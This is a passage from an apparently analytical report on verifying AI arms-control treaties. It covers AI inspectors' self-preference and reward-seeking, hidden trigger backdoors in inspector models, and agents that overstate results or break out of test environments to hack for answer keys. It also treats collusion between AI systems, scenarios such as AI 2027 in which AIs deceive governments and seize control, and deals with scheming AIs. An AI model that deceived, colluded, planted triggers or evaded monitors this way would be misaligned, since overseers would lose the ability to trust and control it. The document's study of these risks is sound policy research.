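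Researchers disagree about the size of the effect. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model may prefer its own answers simply because they are better, which many early studies did not account for. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that the bias remains after allowing for quality. But *CAREBench* (2026), which used three leading models to grade answers about child safety, found no strong sign that they favoured answers from their own model families. The two governments would have to measure the bias in the models they meant to use.

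Models can also mistake their own errors for evidence. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to run a small experiment on other models. GPT-6 Astra gave those models too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. An inspector that made this kind of mistake could accuse a prover of a violation because of a fault in the inspector's own set-up.

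Inspectors should be similarly cautious about laboratory logs written by AI agents. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report that agents' best attempts to invent a training method achieved 15% of the gains of a method devised by people. They warn in the subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise". An inspector that believed such a claim could report a forbidden breakthrough that never happened.

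A more capable inspector would not necessarily avoid these faults. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) cites a study in which stronger reasoning models were more biased judges.

Reinforcement learning, in which an automated *grader* scores a model's work, can also teach the model to aim for a high score instead of the result its developers wanted. These two aims are hard to tell apart as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

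Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy of each on invented documents stating that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other on documents stating the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

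| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the copies grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The copies were not finished products, and safety training might have reduced the effect. Still, an inspector with this tendency could give whatever verdict it expected its graders to reward. If its developers had rewarded it mainly for catching violations, it might accuse too many honest provers. This is one reason to prefer a model with less of this kind of training, which will often be a weaker one.

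Governments could test for this in the same way. They would train one copy of the inspector on documents saying its graders like accusations and another on documents saying they like clean reports, then give both copies the same records. If the verdicts differed much, neither government should rely on the model. Telling the inspector what its graders wanted would be a worse test, because Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognise such set-ups and adjust their behaviour.

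### Whose model inspects

The parties to bilateral arms-control treaties have nearly always inspected each other. The equivalent for AI would be an American model reading Chinese records and a Chinese model reading American ones. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors could also direct a company's own AI agents to search its files. These agents would be familiar with the files and could provide useful leads, but a rival government could not rely on them to report everything.

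A government or company could plant hidden behaviour in an inspector by training it to judge normally unless a secret phrase appears, and then to answer "permitted". The prover would put the phrase into its forbidden requests. A four-word phrase drawn from a list of 10,000 words would have 10¹⁶ possibilities, and trying them all at a million a second would take about 300 years. Even with the weights, researchers can't yet read a model's inner workings well enough to rule out such a trigger. A verifier could plant hidden behaviour too, for example by training its model to raise false alarms so that people had to open the prover's files.

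Rewording each record before the inspector reads it might remove a secret trigger phrase, but a trigger could also be a topic or a writing style. Fear of hidden features has already held back electronics for checking nuclear warheads, and a model with billions of weights would probably cause at least as much suspicion.

The two governments could instead train the inspector together. Covenant-72B, the model trained over ordinary internet connections, took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. At 30% of their peak speed, 1,000 H100s could do this in 19 days, so each government could repeat the run on its own chips and compare the final weights. If engineers could make the training exactly reproducible, matching weights would show that nobody had altered them afterwards, but the training text could still contain planted triggers. Covenant-72B also performs only about as well as a Meta model from 2023,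 so an inspector trained with so little computation might be too weak for difficult judgements.

More simply, each side could supply its own inspector model, and both models could read every sample. Neither side would then have to trust the other's model, but they would need a rule for cases where the models disagree.

| Verifier's model | Prover's model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The work is permitted, or a disguise fooled both models |
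| Flag | Flag | A violation, or a mistake that both models make |
| Flag | Pass | A violation that the prover's model missed or ignored, or a false alarm |
| Pass | Flag | Probably an honest mistake, since the prover gains nothing by accusing itself |

Requiring both models to flag a sample would reduce false alarms, as in the earlier calculation, but the prover could then block every accusation by building a blind spot into its own model. If one flag were enough, the verifier could force a review whenever it liked. When the models disagree, there should therefore be another check that neither side controls, such as a third country's model or a factual test of the disputed job.

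The pattern of disagreements is also useful evidence. Before the agreement starts, both models could judge the same 10,000 harmless test records. Suppose the verifier's model flagged ten that the prover's model passed. If it later flagged 200 such records out of 10,000 real ones, the two sides would know something was wrong, even if they couldn't yet tell which model was making the errors.

Supplying two models doesn't help if both have the same blind spot. Carro and colleagues found that adding more AI judges did not significantly improve a group's accuracy. When identical models discussed a question, a minority with the right answer gave way more often than a minority with the wrong one. In panels of different models, a minority with the wrong answer gave way more often. The two governments should therefore choose models with different origins and have each give its verdict before it sees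 the other's.

### Which jobs tolerate a large gap

The table assumes that the monitoring equipment is secure and that the AI under inspection is much more capable than the inspector.

| Job | Can the inspector be much weaker? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing hashes and replayed outputs | Yes | The match doesn't depend on what the output means |
| Counting chips and adding up computation | Yes | The totals come from physical records |
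| Checking a formal proof | Yes | An ordinary program can check every step, though people must agree on what to prove |
| Comparing research logs with recorded jobs | Partly | Numbers are easy to compare, but a stronger AI could forge consistent logs |
| Recognising disguised training code | Partly | The code may be too hard to follow, but limits on each job's input and computation still apply |
| Judging what a request is for | Partly | Plain requests are easy; a stronger AI could split or disguise the work |
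| Finding flaws in monitoring equipment | No | The stronger AI may find a flaw that the inspector missed |
| Deciding whether new research is dangerous | No | The inspector has to understand the idea and what it could lead to |
| Deciding whether a model is hiding its abilities | No | The inspector may not know what a full effort would look like |

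## What happens after a suspected violation

Suppose the audit room reruns one of the day's 10,000 sampled requests and gets a different answer from the recorded one. A chip may have made a random error, an engineer may have recorded the wrong software version, or someone may have run a banned model. From outside the room, the two governments can't tell which happened.

### From a failed check to a finding

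In Cankaya's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a rerun that doesn't match the record or a disagreement between the two sides' computers leads to an investigation. Cankaya leaves the steps of the investigation to negotiators, but says it must determine whether technical error or malice caused the failure.

The table shows what such a procedure might look like, using the checks available in Cankaya's design and the deadlines in the MIRI agreement.

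| Step | What the prover discloses | What it could settle | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the job on every machine, then on spares | Nothing new | Random hardware errors | Hours |
| Ask for an explanation | Software versions, batch sizes and fault logs | Wrong settings, known software errors | Acknowledgement in 36 hours, explanation in 5 days |
| Third-party review | The same records, shown to neutral experts in the audit room | Disputes over whose machine is wrong | Days to weeks |
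| Human inspection | The building, the servers and the staff | Hidden or altered equipment | Access 24 hours after approval |
| Finding | The conclusion and the evidence for it | Whether it was a fault or a breach, and whose | No deadline |

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation. *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, an online commentary on the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, says that the drafters chose five days because digital developments spread so quickly, and that even five may be too many. Five days is probably too long, because 10,000 H100s running at 30% of their peak speed can reach the MIRI agreement's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about four days. An operator could therefore finish a banned run before its explanation was due.

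An agreement could require the operator to stop the suspected machines during the investigation. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, leaving 10,000 of them idle for six days costs about $2.9 million. The accuser could reimburse the operator if the investigation found no violation.

Neutral experts may be hard to recruit. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

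A finding also has to identify who was responsible, because a company or a few employees might have acted without their government's knowledge. A reader's comment on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, the version of Cankaya's draft posted for public discussion, also raises the possibility that an AI system might break the rules while its operator was trying to comply. Threatening the operator's government would not deter a system that didn't care about being caught.

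### A budget for innocent faults

If the verifier treated every error as a violation, false accusations would soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes as an example of the danger of acting on ambiguous technical evidence. The two sides would therefore test the equipment before the agreement starts, measure how often it fails when no one is cheating, and agree on how many failures to tolerate.

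Suppose honest equipment fails once in 100,000 checks. At 10,000 checks a day, an honest fleet would average three failures a month. If the limit were three failures a month, chance alone would push the fleet over it about every three months. With a limit of eight, this would happen about once in 22 years.

A prover could try to hide cheating within the limit of eight failures a month. If it falsified enough records to add an average of five failures a month, it would have about a 59% chance of staying within the limit in any one month, but only a 4% chance of doing so for six months in a row. In a fleet of 200,000 chips, those records would represent the work of only about three chips. A fault budget therefore lets a prover hide little work when replay is exact.

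The budget has to be much larger when an AI inspector judges what requests are for. Another reader of Cankaya's draft argues that a cheat could stay within the normal range of false alarms and so teach the verifier to ignore alarms. The inspector in the earlier example raises ten false alarms a day, or about 300 a month. Fifty more alarms from real violations could look like an unusually bad month, yet represent about 2.8 million forbidden requests a day across the fleet. The excess would become obvious if it continued, unless the cheating had begun before the two sides measured the normal rate.

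### Who may start an inspection

Under the MIRI agreement, any member can request a *challenge inspection*, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The treaty's executive council, which at first consists of the United States and China, must approve the request unanimously. The host then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. During that time, officials may watch the site and search anyone who leaves. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

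This gives the two most important suspects a veto over inspections of their own sites. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by giving both countries all the data that the treaty's technical body collects, so that each can reach its own conclusion. Using the veto would look suspicious, but it would not show what was in the building.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, no single country can veto a challenge inspection. A member's request goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote against it within 12 hours. Even so, no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. In April 2018, the United States and its allies instead attacked Syrian chemical weapons sites with missiles. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) asks why the United States did not request an inspection first if it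 had such specific intelligence about the sites.

In their June 2026 article for Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute this reluctance to politics. States have not requested challenge inspections when a great power protected the suspected violator, as Russia protected Syria. They therefore propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation. A permanent network would look for anomalies in data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and in readings that operators supply voluntarily.

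Powerful protectors are probably not the only reason states don't request inspections. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention in its early years without requesting one. An accuser may have to reveal how it obtained its information, and it looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. An automatic trigger for inspections would help with both problems.

An international body can also make the accusation itself. In 2020 the staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the Chemical Weapons Convention, found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian forces had carried out several chemical attacks in March 2017. According to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, this was the first time the staff had formally charged a member with using such weapons. A similar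 three-year delay would make a finding about an AI training run almost useless.

Automatic triggers would also need a very low rate of false alarms. In a country with 50 large data centres, one false trigger per site every two and a half years would use up all 20 inspections allowed under the MIRI agreement. A government hiding a violation might even cause anomalies at harmless sites to exhaust the quota.

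### Sanctions, sabotage and strikes

The proposed responses range from withholding chips to bombing data centres. The table gives a rough judgement of each when the violator is a major power.

| Response | Would a government carry it out? | Speed | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping chip deliveries | Probably | Months to years | Low |
| Economic sanctions | Probably, but with many exceptions | Months to years | Low |
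| Cyber sabotage | Possibly | Days, if prepared in advance | Moderate |
| Strikes on the violator's territory | Only in extreme fear | Hours to days | Very high |
| Switching off chips built after the deal | Doubtful once the economy depends on them | Minutes, if the switches work | Moderate |
| Seizing data centres in a third country | Doubtful for the same reason | Hours to days | High |

Plan A already limits chip deliveries to licensed customers, so revoking a violator's licence would be simple. In Plan A's scenario, the world's chip stock grows about tenfold between the end of 2025 and the start of 2029, so a country cut off for that long would end up with roughly a tenth of its former share. But its existing chips would keep working, and China could still make new ones in its own factories.

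Sanctions are also slow, and a determined government may endure them. Scher and colleagues point out that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite UN sanctions. The executive council they propose can also call for sanctions or require a violator to give up hardware, but only by consensus, so it could not punish the United States or China this way without that country's consent.

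If these measures fail, or there is no time to try them, the MIRI agreement allows "protective actions", including cyberattacks, the seizure of chip clusters and military strikes. A single member can take these actions if it has credible evidence of a dangerous project. It must publish a statement explaining what it is attacking and when it will stop, and it may not use the attack to take territory or change a regime. The other members agree in advance not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action afterwards.

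The promise not to retaliate is the least believable part. A nuclear power whose data centres were bombed would be unlikely to accept that the treaty allowed the attack. The precedents Scher and colleagues cite are all attacks on weaker states. The United States and Israel reportedly used Stuxnet, a computer program, to destroy many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, and both bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

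Attacks can also destroy the verifier's sources of information, as happened in Iran in 2025. In 1998, after Iraq obstructed UN inspectors, the United States and Britain bombed Iraqi weapons sites. The inspectors had left before the bombing and didn't return for almost four years, during which American assessments of Iraq's weapons relied on much weaker evidence.

A 2025 theory called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) proposes deterrence without a treaty. If a state made an aggressive bid for sole control of advanced AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and escalating, if necessary, to strikes on data centres. States would refrain from such a bid because they expected sabotage.

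*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM works only if the main governments already believe in it, and that one of them may not have understood the warning. Sabotage may also do too little damage, leaving rivals to choose between giving up and escalating. The paper adds that an unrestricted race also risks escalation. Verification could make MAIM less dangerous by giving governments better evidence than rumours of a breakthrough, but it would not make an attack on a major power any safer.

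### Destroying the compute built after a deal

Plan A lets both countries keep building data centres, so if the deal broke down they could race much faster than before. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from the research organisation Forethought, estimates the danger using Plan A's own figures. Total compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. Each tenfold increase makes an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would then take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

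Plan A would let each country destroy the other's new compute. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, describes two methods in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. New chips could be designed to stop working unless they kept receiving codes from the rival country. The United States and China could also build their new data centres abroad, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal collapsed, China could seize the American sites without attacking the United States, and the staff would probably destroy the chips first. Kokotajlo hopes this would offer a way to avoid a world war.

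Forethought doubts that a rival could shut down or destroy the violator's data centres quickly enough. The violator could first copy its AI model's weights to another site, or secretly disable the off switches. The rival would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the violator could soon rebuild. By the late 2030s, this would mean destroying most of the physical economy.

An even bigger doubt is whether a government would actually punish a violation. The fear of retaliation that stops a country from starting a nuclear war could also stop it from punishing a violation, because its rival would destroy its data centres in return. Punishment could also leave the country weaker relative to its rival. In Plan A's scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20%. If only the older chips kept in storage survived, the American share would be 80% and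 the Chinese share 8%. China would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much.

Suppose a government expects to lose 30% of everything it values if both sides destroy their new compute, and 100% if a rival's project ends in disaster. If destroying the compute would certainly prevent the disaster, the government should do it only when it thinks the chance of disaster is above 30%. If the economy depended on AI so heavily that the loss would be 60%, the chance would have to be above 60%. The threat to destroy the compute therefore becomes less credible as the economy depends more on the new data centres.

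Kokotajlo accepts much of this, and thinks destroying data centres should have serious consequences so that governments don't do it over tariffs. They would settle lesser disputes through ordinary diplomatic pressure. Kokotajlo concedes that if a new American president began an intelligence explosion that other governments thought was probably safe, they might not dare to stop it. Even then, the world would have had several more years to study the risks than in today's race.

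The commentator Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, warns that a government that expected to lose its data centres might attack first, perhaps because of a false alarm. Some nuclear weapons can survive a first strike, so a government that receives a warning can wait to see whether it is real, but data centres are exposed to attack.

### What AI could speed up and what people would decide

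AI systems could considerably shorten the early steps of an investigation. They could rerun a failed job under many possible software settings, search old recordings for similar failures, and compare fault logs from thousands of machines. The neutral experts would then receive a short list of likely causes, each with a test they could repeat.

The main proposals leave the later decisions to people. In the MIRI agreement, the two governments approve inspections and decide whether a member has broken the rules, and individual states decide whether to use force. In Plan A, national regulators judge whether research is dangerous, and political leaders decide whether to destroy the rival's compute.

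As an exception, Forethought suggests that the two sides could program highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres without human approval when they detected a violation, because leaders might hesitate for days. This would make the threat more credible but remove the last chance to notice a mistake. With the fault budget described above, an honest site exceeds its limit about once in 22 years, so among 50 such sites this would happen about every five months. An automatic attack would need far stronger evidence than an automatic inspection, and gathering it would use up some of the time saved by automation.

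### Whether evidence keeps states in an agreement

Friedman's main objection is that monitoring can reveal a breach but can't give a state reasons to stay in an agreement as its leaders, technology and relative power change. The United States and China may both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who should lead. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. But Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. Friedman notes that Plan A itself estimates about a 48% chance that the deal would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years.

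Leaders can also explain evidence away. In several of Plan A's failure scenarios, the monitoring works but officials persuade themselves that a dangerous project is safe. Kokotajlo says the authors worry most about regulators mistakenly approving a project. Publishing the research would let rival companies and outside scientists challenge a bad decision, though leaders could ignore them too.

Defenders of verification reply that political will depends partly on what governments can check. Harack and colleagues argue that research done now can make future agreements possible by reducing their cost and the security risks of inspection. Friedman also supports verification research but would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse.

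New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, supports both sides. Verification worked for years. Each country was allowed up to 18 inspections a year, and they carried out more than 300 in total before the pandemic interrupted them in 2020. Verification then ended because of a war that had little to do with the treaty. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to let inspections resume, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation. Russia announced the breach publicly, so the United States didn't have to detect it. The United States responded by withholding some of its own data, but this didn't bring the inspectors back, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

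The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 is an even clearer example of Friedman's point. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments, but this did not keep the United States in the deal. It withdrew in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits the following year, and inspectors could report this promptly because they were still in the country.

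Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, any of the major powers that had joined could demand the return of UN sanctions. The sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia and China couldn't protect Iran with a veto. When Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, the sanctions returned, but Russia and China refused to recognise them.

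The MIRI agreement is designed to make leaving harder. A state has to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters before leaving. After that, other states may still attack any dangerous project it starts. These terms might hold back a small country, but a major power that wanted to leave in order to race would have little reason to give up its chips first.

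## AIs that make agreements themselves, and the case for acting first

Under the main proposals, governments make the agreement, and AI systems at most help check it. More capable systems could also take part in the bargaining. An AI might negotiate for a state, drafting terms and predicting what the other side will accept, while officials decide whether to sign. It might bargain with people on its own behalf, for example by offering to reveal security flaws in return for money spent on something it values. AI systems might also make agreements with each other. If people don't set the terms and can't check them, this is an *autonomous deal*.

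One negotiation can combine all of these. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario by the AI Futures Project, an American AI loyal to people negotiates with two AIs that are not, one of which advises the Chinese government. They agree on an arms-control treaty and on how to divide the rest of the universe. The American AI reports both parts to the White House, but the other two disclose only the treaty to the governments they advise. China signs the treaty without knowing that it is part of a larger deal between the AIs.

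### Promises that the other side can inspect

A government can't prove that it will keep a promise, because its leaders may be lying and their successors may change course. A program's behavior depends on its code, so an AI that could show its code might make a more credible promise than a state can. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), Critch, Dennis and Russell compare reading an AI's code to one company reading another's bylaws.

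In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how open code changes the prisoner's dilemma. In this example, two AIs each choose whether to keep a promise. The table shows what one of them receives, using payoffs from *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026).

| Own choice | Other keeps its promise | Other breaks its promise |
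|---|---|---|
| Keep | 2 | −1 |
| Break | 3 | 0 |

Each AI receives 1 more by breaking the promise, whatever the other AI does, so both break it and receive 0. Now suppose each side submits a program that reads the other's code before it chooses. One such program, CliqueBot, keeps its promise if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise breaks it. If both sides submit CliqueBot, each receives 2. If one side switches to any other program, CliqueBot breaks its promise and the side that switched receives at most 0. Neither side can gain by changing its program alone, so the pair is a *program equilibrium*.

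CliqueBot is fragile because one extra space in the other program's code ends the cooperation. A sturdier program, DupocBot, cooperates only if it finds a mathematical proof, within a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate. Critch, Dennis and Russell showed that two DupocBots cooperate if the permitted length is large enough, even though each needs a proof about the other.

Programs can also simulate each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) studies programs that avoid an endless loop by sometimes acting without running a simulation. Suppose a program keeps its promise without simulating 5% of the time, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after 20 programs on average. A program that always broke its promise could exploit this one only 5% of the time, for an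 average payoff of 0.15 instead of the 2 it would get by keeping its promise.

Today's leading AI systems consist mostly of weights, which nobody can read the way they would read code. A rival with a copy of the weights could test the model on millions of cases, but the model might recognise the tests and behave differently. The rival would also have to know that the copy matched the model in use. Two AIs in different countries might therefore need hash commitments and replay to verify their own deal, as two governments would for a treaty.

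Two AIs could also build a successor together and let it replace them both. Each would then only have to check the successor's design, instead of relying on the other's future behaviour. Two governments that jointly trained an AI inspector would be doing something similar on a much smaller scale.

### Experiments with models that read programs

Language models can already predict the behaviour of short programs fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 programs that play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed the comments and class names, and 84% of the time when they scrambled every name in the code. Newer models would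 probably do better.

The researchers then had copies of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, write programs to play against each other. After each match, a copy could read its opponent's last program and rewrite its own. The researchers told some copies only to maximise their score, told others to avoid deception as well, and allowed the rest to deceive. The deceptive copies wrote programs designed to mislead a reader, but they did not score much better than their opponents.

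In a simulation of which type would spread, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over the population in the prisoner's dilemma and remain stable. In a harder game about collecting coins, the copies that simply maximised their score displaced the other two types. Open code made cooperation possible in these games, but cooperation wasn't the usual result.

These programs were a few lines of Python, far simpler than a neural network. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters of each other's strategies, which is closer to how AI systems might deal with each other in practice. An approximate reading gives less assurance than a proof, so each side would have to accept some risk of betrayal.

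AIs might cooperate with much less information than a full copy of each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that have only rough information about their opponent, such as that it comes from the same company. In simulated populations, more information about the opponent increased both how much cooperation could last and how much emerged. The researchers treat this as a model of collusion, because AI systems that are supposed to report each other may both do better by not reporting.

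This matters when two models, one from each country, do the inspecting. The more they know about each other, the more easily they could overlook the same violation, which is another reason to keep their verdicts separate.

### The treaty in AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a deal between two AIs that ends in disaster. By 2028 the leading American AI has its own aims, which its developers have failed to detect. Its Chinese rival has different hidden aims, but the two agree to support each other against people. Each then persuades its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons.

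In 2029, with both countries heavily armed, the AIs propose to end the standoff by replacing themselves with a new system, Consensus-1, instructed to help America, China and everyone else flourish. The two AIs design it and its hardware together, and the United States replaces the old model on its chips under international monitoring. The inspectors can confirm that the replacement has taken place, but they can't tell that Consensus-1 has inherited the aims of the two AIs. It kills almost everyone in 2030.

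The story's events are invented, so they aren't evidence that any of this will happen. The story itself compares predicting such capable systems to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. But it does illustrate how monitoring can fail even when its results are correct. The inspectors checked which model was running, but they needed to know what it would do.

### The timing argument

Scenarios like this suggest a reason to build verification early:

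1. Weaker AIs can help people check an agreement between states.
2. Stronger AIs could reach terms among themselves that people can't check.
3. Monitoring that people install after that point may serve the AIs' agreement instead of the states'.
4. Therefore, monitoring that people can check themselves must come first.

In Plan A, American and Chinese auditors begin monitoring data centres soon after the deal, and AI systems take over some powers of government only around 2040. By then, according to Astral Codex Ten, the AIs of different countries and companies might settle their conflicts through "incomprehensible economic bargaining". People would therefore accept deals they can't follow, but only after years of research had convinced them that the AIs making those deals were trustworthy.

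Weaker AIs are better at checking facts than at making judgements, so an early system could show which chips exist and whether they trained a banned model. It would be much worse at showing that two AIs had made a deal.

Stronger AIs could hide the terms of their agreements from people, and the limits on data-centre traffic would do little to prevent this. In the earlier example, a capped rack under replay could still leak about 60 kilobytes a second. At that rate, stealing a model would be very slow, but sending a contract of about 10,000 words would take only a second.

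AI agents have already cooperated in ways their developers did not intend. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes how an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, looking for an answer key. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on the incidents involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which agents ended their own runs to get information for others. This shows agents accepting a loss to help each other deceive an evaluator, though it is still far from a lasting agreement between rival systems.

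Terms could also be too hard to understand even if they are public. CupodBot, the reverse of DupocBot, keeps its promise unless it finds a proof that the other program will break its own. Each program is only a few lines long, but in 2022 Critch, Dennis and Russell listed the outcome of a match between them as an open problem. In 2026 Duclaux and colleagues showed that, in the proof system they defined, DupocBot breaks its promise and exploits CupodBot, which keeps its own.

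The way they solved it also counts against the second premise. AI agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines of formal code behind the results, and a proof checker confirmed every theorem. People can therefore rely on reasoning they could not have produced, if the AI supplies a proof and they understand the statement it proves. That could work for a network tap, but it would be much harder for a promise to help two countries flourish, because nobody knows how to state that promise precisely.

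Whether late monitoring would serve the AIs depends on who designs it and who can check the design. In AI 2027, the AI under supervision has designed much of its own monitoring system. Governments could avoid this by accepting only parts that their own engineers understand, such as optical splitters. If they knew which AIs were loyal, they could also ask one to expose a disloyal AI. In the AI Futures Project's later scenario, two AIs spend a week testing each other, but the disloyal one has altered its logs so well that human scientists find the results ambiguous.

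Even if the premises are true, building first would not be enough. The later scenario's treaty begins with measures that people can check. Inspectors shut down about 90% of the world's AI compute and cut the fast cables between many of the remaining chips. The AI Futures Project says these interim measures work only because people invested in them beforehand. But within a year, governments hand enforcement to Consensus-1, which the AIs have designed, and the secret deal survives. A treaty would therefore also need a rule that nobody may remove the old equipment until people have checked its replacement.

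### The case for waiting

Stronger AIs might build far better verification systems than people can. AI 2027 describes an honest version of Consensus-1, in which both countries know how to make a superintelligence obey a treaty and gradually replace their old systems with that superintelligence. If one side cheated when the replacement was 30% complete, it would have to fight that 30% of its own infrastructure as well as its rival. The new systems would also search for hidden data centres, which are the biggest gap in today's proposals. But the plan requires a reliable way to control superintelligence, which nobody has yet.

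Suppose that a monitoring system people can build now would detect 60% of violations. A later system designed by stronger AIs would detect 95% if those AIs were honest and none if they weren't. Relying only on the later system would detect more violations on average if the chance of honesty were above 63%. But governments can also build the first system now and add the second later. Detection would then stay at 60% or more, unless the new system interfered with the old one.

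Early rules may also lock in mistakes. A limit on FLOP could become too loose as algorithms improve, or a ban on chip research could forbid harmless work. Under the MIRI agreement, either the United States or China could block a correction. The risk of locking in mistakes is a stronger objection to setting detailed rules early than to installing equipment early, because governments could keep the equipment when the rules change.

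People may also fail to recognise the danger point. Astral Codex Ten predicts that AI systems will become less aligned gradually, as they grow more independent and better at scheming. In AI 2027, people learn only afterwards which month was their last real chance to keep control. If the change is gradual, a government can't plan around a deadline of "before stronger AIs arrive". This uncertainty is a reason to start early, but it doesn't show how much a government should sacrifice to do so.

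David Dalrymple, a researcher who previously worked on mathematically verified AI safety, doubts that governments will act in time. In *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple argues that global coordination on safe AI use is no longer plausible. The crucial question is then whether well-intentioned AIs can recognise each other and form defensive coalitions. If they can, preventing all agreements between AIs could remove a source of protection. But people would still need a way to tell a defensive coalition from one like the pair in AI 2027.

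### AI that follows a treaty

A government could also use AI to make its own promises more credible. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, proposes that states deploy AI agents that follow instructions unless doing so would violate a particular treaty. For example, if a treaty banned training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a military's AI agent would refuse to plan one, even if a general ordered it to.

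The article presents this as a partial solution to three problems. Monitoring of what states tell their agents to do would not need to be as intrusive. A promise to share the benefits of AI would be harder to abandon, and agents would be less likely to exploit loopholes. The same method might eventually apply to the laws of war or to export controls.

For this to work, the agents must interpret the treaty reliably, either under the general international rules on treaty interpretation or under special rules with a body to settle disputes. The article also argues that a state should be legally responsible for the actions of any agent it deploys, so that it can't blame the software for a breach.

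The proposal's main weakness is that the other side still has to know which agents a state is running. A government could show inspectors a treaty-following model and give forbidden work to another one. The proposal therefore needs much the same verification as any other limit, including a chip inventory and a list of approved models. It also leaves private companies' agents to later work, although companies do most frontier AI development.

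A model with hidden aims might appear to follow a treaty just as it appears to follow its developer's instructions. Governments would also have to accept that an agent might refuse a lawful order in a crisis because it misread a clause of the treaty. They would probably accept this sooner in trade than in the armed forces.

### Bargains with early misaligned AIs

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes bargaining with an AI that has hidden aims but is still too weak to achieve them by force. The developer would offer to donate to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. In return, the AI would stop sabotaging safety research, reveal security flaws it knew about and demonstrate how it could deceive people. It might also disclose the signals that copies of a model could use to collude, which would be especially useful to anyone relying on AI inspectors.

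Suppose such an AI has a 1% chance of gaining everything it wants by waiting for a takeover. The developer offers it something worth 5% as much, and the AI thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer will deliver. The offer is then worth 2.5%, which is more than the 1% from waiting, so the AI should accept. If a later model has a 20% chance of success and the same doubts about the developer, an offer must be worth more than 40%. Small offers can therefore secure cooperation only while the AI is weak.

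The calculation assumes that the AI values resources in proportion to their amount, and a more easily satisfied AI might accept less. Redwood Research considers the method most useful when an AI acts strategically, can remember the bargain in later conversations, and wants something people can provide without giving up much or objecting morally. It defines an early AI as one with at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future, but says it is unclear when an AI stops being early. It guesses that the chance rises sharply once AI can fully automate AI research.

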